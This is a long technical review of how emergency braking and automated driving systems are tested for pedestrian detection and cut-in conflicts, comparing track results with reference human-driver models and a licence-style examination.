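In 2019, none of the cars even gave a warning at night. The rise from 0% to 60% is too large to be luck, and it matters because about 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. But it applies only to an adult crossing in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. Automotive Fleet's *AAA* (2019) reported that cars in AAA's 2019 tests also hit a child dummy in 89% of runs at 20 mph, and AAA did not repeat that test in 2025.

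By day, the Accord warned its driver at 17 to 18 metres from the dummy and started braking at 11 to 12 metres. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, it reacted in three runs, warning at 7 to 11 metres and braking at 6 to 10. A car at 40 km/h needs more than 6 metres to stop even with very hard braking, so in those runs the Accord reacted at about the last moment when it could still stop in time. The Camry started braking at 12 to 14.5 metres in all 20 of its runs, with almost no difference between day and night.

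The Tesla did worst by day with the dummy in ordinary clothing, which should have been the easiest condition. It gave a warning in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because the driver lifted off the accelerator, which makes an electric car's motor brake gently. AAA credits this slowing with avoiding the dummy in three runs. But deceleration never exceeded 0.2 g, and at that rate a car needs over 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The warnings came when the car was 24 to 27 metres away, so it cannot have stopped in time, and the dummy had probably walked clear with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. In the other two runs, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

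AAA's procedure therefore measures a car together with a driver who responds a little. These runs cannot show whether the Tesla would have braked by itself or hit the dummy at full speed if the driver had ignored the warning.

### Reflective clothing

AAA's high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those American road workers wear. At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 13 of 20 runs with the outfit and 12 of 20 without it. Although these combined results were similar, the Accord did worse with the outfit. It reacted in three of five night runs with ordinary clothing but neither warned nor braked in any of the five with the outfit.

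Five runs per condition are too few to prove that the clothing caused the difference. If the Accord reacted in three of ten night runs regardless of clothing, all three would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs by chance about one time in 12. Other testers have found the same thing with other cars, which makes the result more convincing.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* describes night trials of three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Smith (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*, gives more of the results. At 25 mph, the Honda and the Mazda hit most of the dummies whatever they wore. Both slowed for a dummy in black but hit one with reflective strips without slowing. The Subaru failed only once, also with reflective clothing. More street lighting did not reliably help.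 The Mazda slowed much more with 10 lux of added light, but did much worse with 20.

ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that ADAC tested six more cars in October 2026. ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car could still avoid a dummy without high-visibility clothing in the dark, then used that speed for the other trials. All six cars avoided an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Nearly all recognised an adult in standard reflective workwear far too late or not at all. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes CLA recognised a child with reflective clothing and a school bag.

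Because ADAC tested each car at the limit of its ability, even a slight decline in performance would have caused a collision. The test is therefore useful for detecting an effect of clothing but poor for measuring its size. For the same reason, the results are not a sound basis for ranking the six cars, as Fakti.bg's *ADAC* notes.

Reflective strips help drivers recognise pedestrians for a reason that may not apply to software. Workwear has strips around the arms and legs, and David Kidd of IIHS told Smith that drivers quickly recognise their movement as that of a person. People can do this even when the rest of the body is invisible. A detector trained mainly on pictures of ordinary pedestrians may depend on the body's outline instead. In headlights, the strips may be bright enough to wash out that outline, leaving a few glowing bars that look more like a barrier or a road sign than a person.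 A plain vest doesn't change how the arms and legs look, which could be why ADAC's cars coped with it.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. ADAC also blames the software's classification of road users more than the sensors, and expects updates could fix many of the cars. A tester could check the explanation by moving the strips from the limbs to the chest while keeping the reflective area the same. If the car then brakes, the pattern is the problem; if not, the brightness may be overwhelming the camera.

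ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing. None of this is a reason to stop, because most of the protection still comes from the human driver. Dagens PS's *Livsfara* cites figures from the Swedish insurer Folksam showing that, in the dark with dipped headlights, a driver can see a pedestrian wearing a good reflector from up to 125 metres away and one in dark clothes from 20 to 30 metres.

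### Hands-free driving towards a dummy at 40 mph

Emergency braking is a backup for someone who is supposed to be driving. Cummings has tested cars with driver assistance engaged, which may encourage drivers to pay less attention. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she said that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Her team had driven cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph about 200 times, with no hands on the wheel.

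The interview names neither the system nor the study. The details match 243 runs reported in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022), a Duke University study for a road-safety centre based at the University of North Carolina. If this is the study she meant, the cars were 2021 models, and the systems now on sale may behave differently.

The researchers rented three cars of each of two models, labelled A and B. The dummy wore a long-sleeved shirt and jeans, and hung from a cord between two posts. On a sunny track, each car drove at 40 mph with adaptive cruise control and automatic steering engaged. When the car passed a pair of cones 350 feet (107 metres) from the dummy, an assistant started to pull the dummy across the road on a rope. They timed the pull to produce a near miss, with the dummy just clear of the car's path even if the car did not brake.

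Model A did not brake, sound an alert, or give any other sign of detecting the dummy in any of its 120 runs. Model B showed a pedestrian symbol on its screen in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103. In 63% of its runs, the symbol was the only alert, so a driver looking elsewhere would have had no warning.

Model A gave an inattentive driver no help in these runs, but the runs were designed as near misses. An emergency system that brakes only when it predicts a collision could do nothing in such a run and still be working as intended. The result therefore doesn't show that Model A would have hit a person on a collision course with it.

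Model B's results varied between cars and between runs. The table gives the average distance at which the pedestrian symbol appeared, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Car | Clear lane markings | Degraded lane markings |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 59 m (17 m) | 68 m (11 m) |
| B2 | 61 m (22 m) | 62 m (3 m) |
| B3 | 32 m (18 m) | 41 m (14 m) |

At 40 mph, a car covers 32 metres in less than two seconds. Car B3 also braked much less often than the other two. One part of the report says it braked in about 60% of its runs, and another says 50%. Each of the three cars once accelerated with the dummy ahead. When B3 did so, it displayed the pedestrian at 67 metres, braked at 52 and accelerated at 28, then sounded an alarm.

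Some of this variation may come from the rope. B2 detected the dummy at nearly the same distance with both kinds of lane marking, but the dummy was on average 2.9 metres farther across the road with one kind than with the other. Since the speeds of the car and dummy were fixed, the dummy probably set off at different times. The same calculation suggests that B3 met a dummy already well past the middle of the road. This could explain some of its missing braking, because a car has less reason to brake for someone who has left its path, but it less readily explains the late detection. AAA's robotic platform is meant to remove this kind of uncertainty about the dummy's movement.

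The report summarises an earlier study by Cummings and Bauchwitz that used an orange traffic cone as the obstacle. In many runs, the car detected and correctly labelled the cone but did nothing to avoid it. In many others, it did not recognise the cone.

### Lane markings and sun glare

Cummings and colleagues varied the lane markings because they suspected that a car that had trouble detecting its lane might miss a pedestrian. Poor markings had no measurable effect on braking. B1 and B2 seemed to detect the dummy earlier in its crossing when the markings were poor, and the researchers suggest that searching for the lines helped the cars detect it. At least for B2, the dummy's uneven timing is a simpler explanation.

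They also drove the six cars along a 4.5-mile stretch of motorway in North Carolina at 70 mph, 240 times in all, with the sun either high or low. They counted how often the car reminded the driver to touch the wheel. Model B gave a reminder about every 34 seconds. Model A's reminders came 16 to 130 seconds apart, and in eight runs it gave none over the whole distance, which took roughly four minutes.

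The experiment is weak evidence that glare changes how these cars behave, and it did not test whether glare hides a pedestrian. The researchers concluded that glare influenced Model B because 121 of its reminders came with a low sun in view and only 44 with a high sun in view. But a low sun is in view more often, and Model B's reminders came at almost fixed intervals, so more of them would coincide with a visible sun even if glare had no effect. Its total number of reminders rose only from 292 with a high sun to 317 with a low one. Automatic steering cut out twice in the experiment, both times in Model A with a high sun.

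### A hidden vehicle suddenly revealed

A slower or stationary vehicle can be hidden by the car in front until that car changes lanes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, funded trials of this situation at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Kefauver (2026) presented the results in *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios*. The test cars had level 2 driver assistance engaged, and the testers varied how late the hidden vehicle came into view.

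Time to collision is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. These are the six published runs in which the lead vehicle was travelling at 45 mph.

| Time to collision when the vehicle was fully in view | At the warning | At emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.16 s | 1.63 s | 0.91 s |
| 2.05 s | 1.64 s | 0.96 s |
| 1.74 s | 1.41 s | 0.72 s |
| 1.71 s | 1.37 s | 0.69 s |
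| 1.53 s | 1.41 s | None |
| 1.48 s | 1.11 s | None |

Kefauver puts the threshold for emergency braking at about 1.7 seconds in all the vehicles tested, but based on the runs above, it could be anywhere between 1.53 and 1.71 seconds. The cars gave a warning in the last two runs, so they had detected the obstacle, but they did not brake.

The delay before braking may explain this. In the first four runs, braking started 1.0 to 1.2 seconds after the hidden vehicle was fully in view. The same delay in the last two runs would have left about half a second, and by then the test driver may already have steered away. Even when the car braked, it braked late. At 45 mph, 0.7 to 1 second corresponds to 14 to 19 metres. If the hidden vehicle was stationary, the car needed about 25 metres to stop, even at the hardest average braking shown in the presentation, so emergency braking could have softened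 the impact but not prevented it.

The makers also combine their systems differently, and some cars rely more on driver assistance to slow down before the emergency brakes come on. The presentation warns against drawing conclusions about the safety of any particular model, which is sensible because most combinations of speed and timing were tested only once.

### Five runs and a hundred runs

AAA's Accord hit the dummy in three of its five night runs with ordinary clothing, a failure rate of 60%. A car that failed in 60 of 100 runs would have the same rate, but the evidence would be far stronger. A 95% interval gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 failures in 5, its lower limit L and upper limit U are the solutions of

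P(3 or more failures in 5, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(3 or fewer failures in 5, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

The same method works for any number of runs.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 5 runs | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 60 failures in 100 runs | 60% | 50% to 70% |

Five runs are too few to distinguish a car that usually stops from one that almost never does. Even five runs without a collision show only that the failure rate is below about 45%, at 95% confidence. If all 20 of the Camry's runs are treated as one condition, the limit falls to 14%. For Model A, 120 runs without a response put the true response rate in that scene below 2.5%.

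Measuring distances gives more information from a small number of runs. The Camry's 20 braking distances all fell within a 2.5-metre range, which is better evidence of consistency than 20 successes alone. The Malibu was much less consistent. In two night runs, it started braking at 8.8 and 8.9 metres, but it hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the first and stopped with more than a metre to spare in the second.

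Some variation between runs is normal when a system is close to its detection threshold, as the Accord probably was at night. That explanation is less convincing for B2, whose detection distance varied by tens of metres in bright sunshine.

Repeating runs with one car also cannot show how another car of the same model would behave. If Cummings and colleagues had rented only B3, they would have reported that Model B often fails to brake. They suggest that some cameras may not have been correctly calibrated. AAA had dealers calibrate the sensors on three of its four cars before testing. Its results therefore describe well-maintained cars, while the rented cars may be more like those on the road.

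### Whether the dummies are realistic enough

A dummy may not look human to every sensor. A thermal camera, for example, would detect little difference between an unheated dummy and its surroundings. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes using heated dummies for this reason. In those tests, every car passed the daytime tests, but only the one with a thermal camera passed all the night tests. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so an independent tester should repeat the comparison.

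To check that a dummy is realistic enough for ordinary cameras and radar, a tester can include a condition in which the car should succeed. The Accord braked for AAA's dummy in all ten daytime runs, so an unconvincing dummy cannot explain its failures at night. There is no such check for Model A, which did not respond to the inflatable dummy in any condition. It might have responded to a real person or to a dummy with moving legs. Even so, a human driver would not deliberately hit an inflatable figure in a shirt and jeans.

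### Small samples and familiar tests

The AAA, IIHS and ADAC clothing trials covered 13 cars in total, and the testers did not choose them at random. The trials show that several emergency braking systems from different makers can fail to detect pedestrians in reflective clothing, but we can't use them to estimate what share of cars on the road have this problem.

Makers can also tune their cars to a test they know in advance. An IIHS tester told Michigan Public (2024) that only a handful of systems had earned the top rating a few years earlier, but that many now do. He saw this as real progress, and AAA's night results support that view. But the Honda CR-V, rated "advanced" in the institute's standard night test, one level below the Forester's "superior", still hit most of the dummies in the clothing trials. No required test includes reflective workwear. If testers kept some scenes secret,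 as a licensing examiner would have to, the results would show how much of a good rating depends on familiar conditions.

### What the results mean for driverless cars

These results do not apply directly to automated driving systems. Emergency braking is designed for cars with a human driver, so its makers have good reason to give it a high criterion, in signal detection terms, so that it brakes only when a collision is almost certain. A driverless car can slow gently for a possible pedestrian before there is an emergency. Many driverless cars also have lidar, which should help in the dark, but a Nio with lidar did poorly in dense fog in ADAC's tests, according to Origo.

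The method transfers to automated vehicles. Virginia Tech (2025) describes an automated pickup truck turning at a junction while software from a Swedish proving ground moved a dummy into its path. The truck stopped in time in several runs. Apart from demonstrations like this and the track runs for the University of Michigan's licence-style test, outsiders have published few such tests of driverless vehicles. A trial with reflective workwear would cost little to add, and its results would most benefit police officers and road workers.

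A driverless trial would still need a human result for comparison. Like most of the detector studies, the AAA, IIHS and ADAC trials did not include one.

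## Comparison with a model of an attentive human driver

Counting collisions does not establish whether a good driver would have collided too. This matters most on public roads, where other road users start many of the conflicts. If a van swerves in a few metres ahead of a much faster car, nobody could stop in time, so the collision is no evidence against the car's software. But a collision is a serious failure if the van drifts across slowly from 60 metres ahead.

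Researchers and regulators use reference driver models to judge whether an attentive human could have avoided a collision. Such a model calculates when and how hard an attentive human would have braked or steered in a given conflict. A tester puts the model and the automated driving system through the same conflict, with the same speeds and distances. If both collide, the collision was probably unavoidable. If only the system collides, it has done worse than an attentive driver.

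### The driver models in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains two of these models. It covers automated lane keeping, in which an automated system drives the car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) classes this as level 3 automation.

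Under the regulation, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Authorities can take guidance from either model on what a competent and careful driver could have prevented when another vehicle cuts in, brakes suddenly, or leaves the lane to reveal an obstacle. These are the values for a cut-in:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| When the cut-in counts as perceived | The other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two paths are due to meet and the gap is below a safe distance |
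| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk, then 0.75 s to react | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Time to collision is below 2 s | None |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk, up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full force | 12.65 m/s³ |

The first model ignores movements of up to 0.375 metres because vehicles normally wander a little within their lanes. The second model compares two times instead. It treats a vehicle ahead as a possible danger if

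sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + both vehicles' lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s

The left side is the time the other vehicle needs to reach the car's path, and the right side is roughly the time the car needs to pass it completely. If the other vehicle would get there first, the model checks whether the gap is large enough. With v as the car's speed and u as the other vehicle's, it starts to slow the car when the gap is less than

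0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 4 metres

This is the distance at which the car could still stop comfortably if the other vehicle braked hard to a standstill. The further the gap falls below this distance, the harder the model brakes. Neither model can steer.

### A worked cut-in

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) and a van in the next lane, at 72 km/h (20 m/s), starts to move across in front of it. The car avoids the van if

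gap > Δv·t + Δv²/(2a)

where Δv is the closing speed, here 10 m/s, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car gains on the van before it brakes, and the second is the distance it gains while braking down to the van's speed. The formula assumes that the van's speed stays constant.

For the first UN model, the delay is 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which costs about as much distance as another 0.3 seconds of delay. With t = 1.45 seconds and a = 7.6 m/s², the smallest gap from which the model avoids the van is

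10 × 1.45 + 10²/(2 × 7.6) = 14.5 + 6.6 = 21.1 metres

| Closing speed | Gained while reacting | Gained while braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 7.3 m | 1.6 m | 8.9 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 14.5 m | 6.6 m | 21.1 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 29.0 m | 26.3 m | 55.3 m |

The reaction time chosen for the model can determine the result of the comparison. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who reacts half a second later than the first model would need 26.1 metres to avoid a collision. If the van moved across 24 metres ahead, the first model would avoid it, but the slower driver would hit it at about 20 km/h.

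The regulation also applies the same formula directly to the system, using 6 m/s² and 0.35 seconds. The delay is counted from a later point than in the first model, when the van's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, so the requirement is closer to the first model's than these values suggest. The rule applies only if the van's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. In the example, the system must avoid the van if the gap is more than 11.8 metres at that point. The car gains 7.2 metres on the van in 0.72 seconds, so the gap was 19 metres when the movement became visible, close to the first model's 21.1 metres.

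Both models are supposed to represent the same competent and careful driver, but they behave very differently at the same speeds. The first does not brake until the gap is below 20 metres, where the time to collision falls to two seconds. The second starts to react at any gap below about 110 metres if the van is heading for the car's path. At 90 metres, a van one metre to the side would meet that condition by drifting at 10 centimetres a second.

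### How real drivers compare with the models

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with human drivers. They used recordings from an American study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. From these they reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver braked to avoid it. In simulation, they removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and applied each model's response.

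| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braking began with the other vehicle still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 conflicts would have ended in a collision. The first model failed to prevent three of those 24 collisions. The 95% interval for its failure rate is wide, from about 3% to 32%.

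The human drivers' clean record is partly a result of how the events were selected, because a near-crash is by definition a conflict that ended without a collision. However, only three of the 685 events that Olleja and colleagues started from were crashes, so including crashes would probably have changed little. Olleja and colleagues also left out drivers whose distraction had contributed to the conflict, and cases in which the driver steered instead of braking. But two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, and nobody had chosen them for their skill, so a model of a competent and careful driver should do at least as well.

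All three of the first model's collisions involved a vehicle that moved sideways quickly. The model starts braking 1.15 seconds after the vehicle leaves the middle of its lane, however fast the vehicle is moving sideways. If a car 1.8 metres wide left the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s, it would be 1.25 metres over the line before the model braked.

The second model has the opposite problem. In five conflicts it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had already found that in ordinary motorway traffic it often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane line.

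If the benchmark driver reacts too slowly, testers can excuse a system for collisions that people would have avoided. They can also fault a system for collisions that nobody would have avoided, if the benchmark is so cautious that it had already slowed for a slight drift that people ignore. Excess caution is the safer error, but *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that too careful a reference driver could make automated vehicles so conservative that they delay their own journeys.

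### Why reaction time has no fixed value

In a laboratory, reaction time can be measured from when a light comes on to when the participant presses a button. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), summarising work by Engström and colleagues (2022), explains that traffic often has no such clear starting point. Engström and colleagues proposed measuring from the first surprising evidence instead.

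In this model, drivers expect other road users to behave in certain ways and revise those expectations as surprising evidence accumulates. They respond once there is enough evidence that they need to. A driver on a motorway expects a van in the next lane to stay there, and a slight drift is consistent with that. If the van keeps moving slowly towards the line, the driver may take two or three seconds to conclude that it is changing lanes, but if it swerves, the evidence is overwhelming within half a second.

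Waymo uses a simple version of this idea, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes as a straight-line relationship:

response time = b + m × ramp-up time

The model's response time is b + m × ramp-up time, where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising evidence takes to build up, and b and m come from data on human drivers. If b is 0.5 seconds and m is 0.6 (invented values), a swerve with a ramp-up time of half a second gives a response time of 0.8 seconds, and a slow drift with a ramp-up time of three seconds gives 2.3 seconds. The second driver is as attentive as the first, and the slow drift also leaves more time to brake.

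A model of this kind should avoid the first UN model's problem with fast cut-ins, because it responds sooner when the evidence builds faster. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering it for future benchmarks. They also suggest a smaller change, making the UN models account for how quickly the other vehicle is approaching sideways.

The surprise-based approach still requires an analyst to judge when the evidence first became surprising. If the analyst places that moment half a second later, the model brakes later too. Independent analysts would need to mark the same conflicts and get similar answers before a regulator could rely on the result.

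### Waymo's tests of its own system

Waymo's reference driver model is called NIEON, short for a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. Waymo fitted the model's response times to those of people who were looking at the road when a conflict arose. The model therefore represents a better driver than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

Waymo tests its system and the model in conflicts that another road user starts, and compares them on all collisions and on collisions that cause injury. It can make the test stricter by lowering b, which has much the same effect as choosing a quicker percentile of human drivers. Waymo chooses b based on the level of risk it considers acceptable, so it sets the standard its own system has to meet.

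Waymo researchers also applied the model to fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, which they reconstructed in simulation. Scanlon and colleagues reported in 2022 that the model, when responding to another road user's mistake, would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own system would have prevented 75% of them and reduced the risk by 93%.

A comparison with the drivers in the original crashes would have been unfair to people, because drivers who avoid a fatal crash do not appear in the records. Using the model removes that bias. Its results also suggest that even an attentive driver could not have prevented more than a third of these crashes. The difference between the model and Waymo's system is less certain. The model prevented five-eighths of the crashes and Waymo's system six-eighths, which suggests a small sample, and the gap may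 be only one or two crashes. Waymo tested its own system against its own model, so an independent group needs to repeat the test.

### The 2026 regulation

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Canadian law firm Bennett Jones writes in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the framework covers automation levels 3 to 5 and consists of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. Manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

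GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the new rules put less weight on fixed tests and pass marks than on a company's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after launch. The rules therefore leave the meaning of "competent and careful" largely to guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal of May 2026 that each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, either by using a reference driver or by assessing the system's behaviour.

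This approach would avoid writing another faulty driver model into law. But it would let each company define the driver it has to match, so two companies could meet the same standard with very different reference drivers. If regulators gave every company the same recorded near-crashes, they could at least check whether each company's reference driver brakes at about the same time as the real drivers did.

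Regulation No. 157 can also still be amended, but the April 2026 industry proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) concerns incident reporting.

### Whether an attentive human is the right standard

An attentive driver is a stricter standard than an average driver. It is a sensible minimum because a company would struggle to defend a collision that any attentive driver would have avoided.

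The model's performance is too low to serve as the maximum expected of an automated system. In the cut-in example, a system that braked at full force after half a second would need a gap of only 11.6 metres. If the van moved across with a gap of 15 metres, that system would avoid it, while the first UN model would hit it at nearly the full closing speed. The United Nations regulation acknowledges that a system may prevent some collisions that a human could not, and requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

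Testers should compare the system and the model separately for each kind of conflict, because an overall comparison, like an overall crash rate, can hide poor performance in particular kinds.

The UN models cannot show what a person would have seen, because they receive the exact position and speed of the other vehicle. Testers can add poor lighting to a scenario, but the models' reaction times do not change to account for it. For a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, a tester would first have to measure how far away attentive drivers notice such a person, then start the model's reaction time at that distance.

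The most serious omission is what good drivers do before a conflict begins. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 mph. A driver with the first UN model's delay of 1.15 seconds would travel 15.4 metres before braking and hit the child at full speed, so a tester who relied on that model would call the collision unpreventable. But a driver who had slowed to 20 mph on the approach, and who could brake within half a second, would have stopped in time. The tester would therefore miss the system's main mistake, which was arriving too fast.

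Regulation No. 157 separately requires "anticipatory behaviour", and the second model has a little of it, since it slows for a vehicle that is only drifting. But neither model would slow for a van with nobody in sight. Waymo's collision-avoidance test has a similar limit because it covers only responses to conflicts that others start. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated tests more broadly for concentrating on avoiding collisions and neglecting the rest of good driving. The University of Michigan's licence-style test instead uses human braking to grade how difficult each conflict is.

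A tester could start the comparison before a child appears, by recording the speed and position of attentive drivers as they pass the parked van without knowing what the test is about. A system that passed much faster than they did would lose marks even if no child appeared. The tester would still have to decide which drivers to count as careful, since many attentive people drive past parked vans too fast.

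## A licence-style examination for automated vehicles

A licensing authority has to judge many conflicts, so it needs a fixed set of them, a pass mark, and some reason to think that a vehicle that passes will also cope with situations outside the test. Researchers at the University of Michigan have built an examination along these lines. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) and report the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026).

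The examination has two parts. In the Behavioral Competency Test, a vehicle faces predefined situations of graded difficulty. In the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives laps in simulated traffic where other drivers make dangerous mistakes far more often than real drivers do. Neither part requires access to the vehicle's software.

### Fourteen skills, graded by braking

The first part tests 14 behavioural competencies, or basic driving skills, such as following another vehicle or stopping for a pedestrian. They cover the crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021.

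For each skill, the examiner controls one to three quantities. In a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead of the car under test, these are the gap between the two vehicles and the difference in their speeds when the other vehicle starts to move sideways. The other vehicle then changes lane at a constant speed, whatever the car under test does. The researchers calculate how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision and compare this with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins.

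| Risk level | Braking needed in a cut-in | Human drivers who braked harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 m/s² | More than 80% |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | 10% to 80% |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | 1% to 10% |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Under 1% |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | Beyond the grip of tyres on a dry road |

The researchers leave out trivial and infeasible cases and sample the rest most densely where the risk is high. The 14 skills have 783 cases in all, and the car attempts each case three times. The car fails a case if it collides in any of the three runs, fails a skill if it fails any case, and fails the test if it fails any skill.

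Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that a vehicle that passes every case has the skill. This figure depends on an assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The region of similar cases that a pass covers has the radius

γ = 1/δ

where δ is the risk of the case, so a pass in an easy case covers more ground than a pass in a hard one. The researchers set the chance of a hidden failure inside that region to zero. Driving software may not behave so smoothly.

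### How Autoware did

The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system designed for level 4, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. They bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position and speed of every road user. The system passed the tests for six skills.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
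| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow another vehicle | 40 | 0% |
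| Respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Stop for a vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |

In the two pedestrian skills, Autoware performed much better on a crosswalk than away from one, though it approached at 5 m/s (11 mph) in both. On a crosswalk, it started braking within 1.5 seconds and stayed at least 4.5 metres back while the pedestrian was in its path. Away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs, including some in which the person stepped out more than 20 metres ahead. At 5 m/s, a car can stop in about 6 metres with gentle braking. Where the researchers could time Autoware's braking, it began 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out and was usually too soft. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car got past before the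 pedestrian reached its path.

Collisions were about as common in low-risk runs (21 of 27) as in high-risk runs (33 of 45). Better sensors would not have helped, because Autoware already had the pedestrian's exact position. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, attributes the collisions to Autoware's failure to recognise that someone away from a crosswalk intends to cross. The woman killed in Tempe was also crossing away from a crosswalk.

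Autoware failed in different ways on other skills. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, Autoware did not steer aside in any of 153 runs. In its six collisions with vehicles turning right, it did not brake, although in runs that began almost identically it braked and avoided the other vehicle. When Autoware itself was turning right and collided, its average braking was about as hard as necessary, but it typically lost more than half of its speed in the last second, which a tester who recorded only average braking would have missed.

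### What a pass means

The pass mark depends only on collisions, so a car can pass while driving badly. Autoware typically stayed 8.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, nearly three times the 3 seconds that driving manuals recommend. When a vehicle drifted in from the next lane, Autoware's front end drew level with it without touching it in 31 of 108 runs. Liu and colleagues sort collision-free runs into five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but these categories do not affect whether the car passes.

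The pass mark is also very strict. No human drivers took the test, and the calculation of required braking appears to leave out reaction time. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a gap of about 1.8 metres would count as feasible, while the first United Nations driver model needs 8.9 metres. Many attentive drivers would probably fail the cut-in skill, which Autoware passed. Failing a skill is therefore much stronger evidence of poor driving when the failures include easy cases, as they did with pedestrians.

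Liu and colleagues also reported six passes in the 2025 version, which called this part the Driver Licensing Test, but for a different set of six skills. That time, Autoware failed the cut-in and the drift from the next lane, and passed the left turn across traffic and the roundabout entry. With vehicles turning right, it failed 39 of 72 cases in the 2025 version and three of 72 in the 2026 version. The software, the simulator or the details of the cases may have changed, so comparing the two scores does not measure progress. An authority that issued licences would have to keep all three constant and show that a repeat examination gives the same result.

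### Making rare mistakes common

The second part is meant to find failures that the list of 14 skills doesn't cover, and to estimate the vehicle's crash rate without driving the enormous distances that road testing requires.

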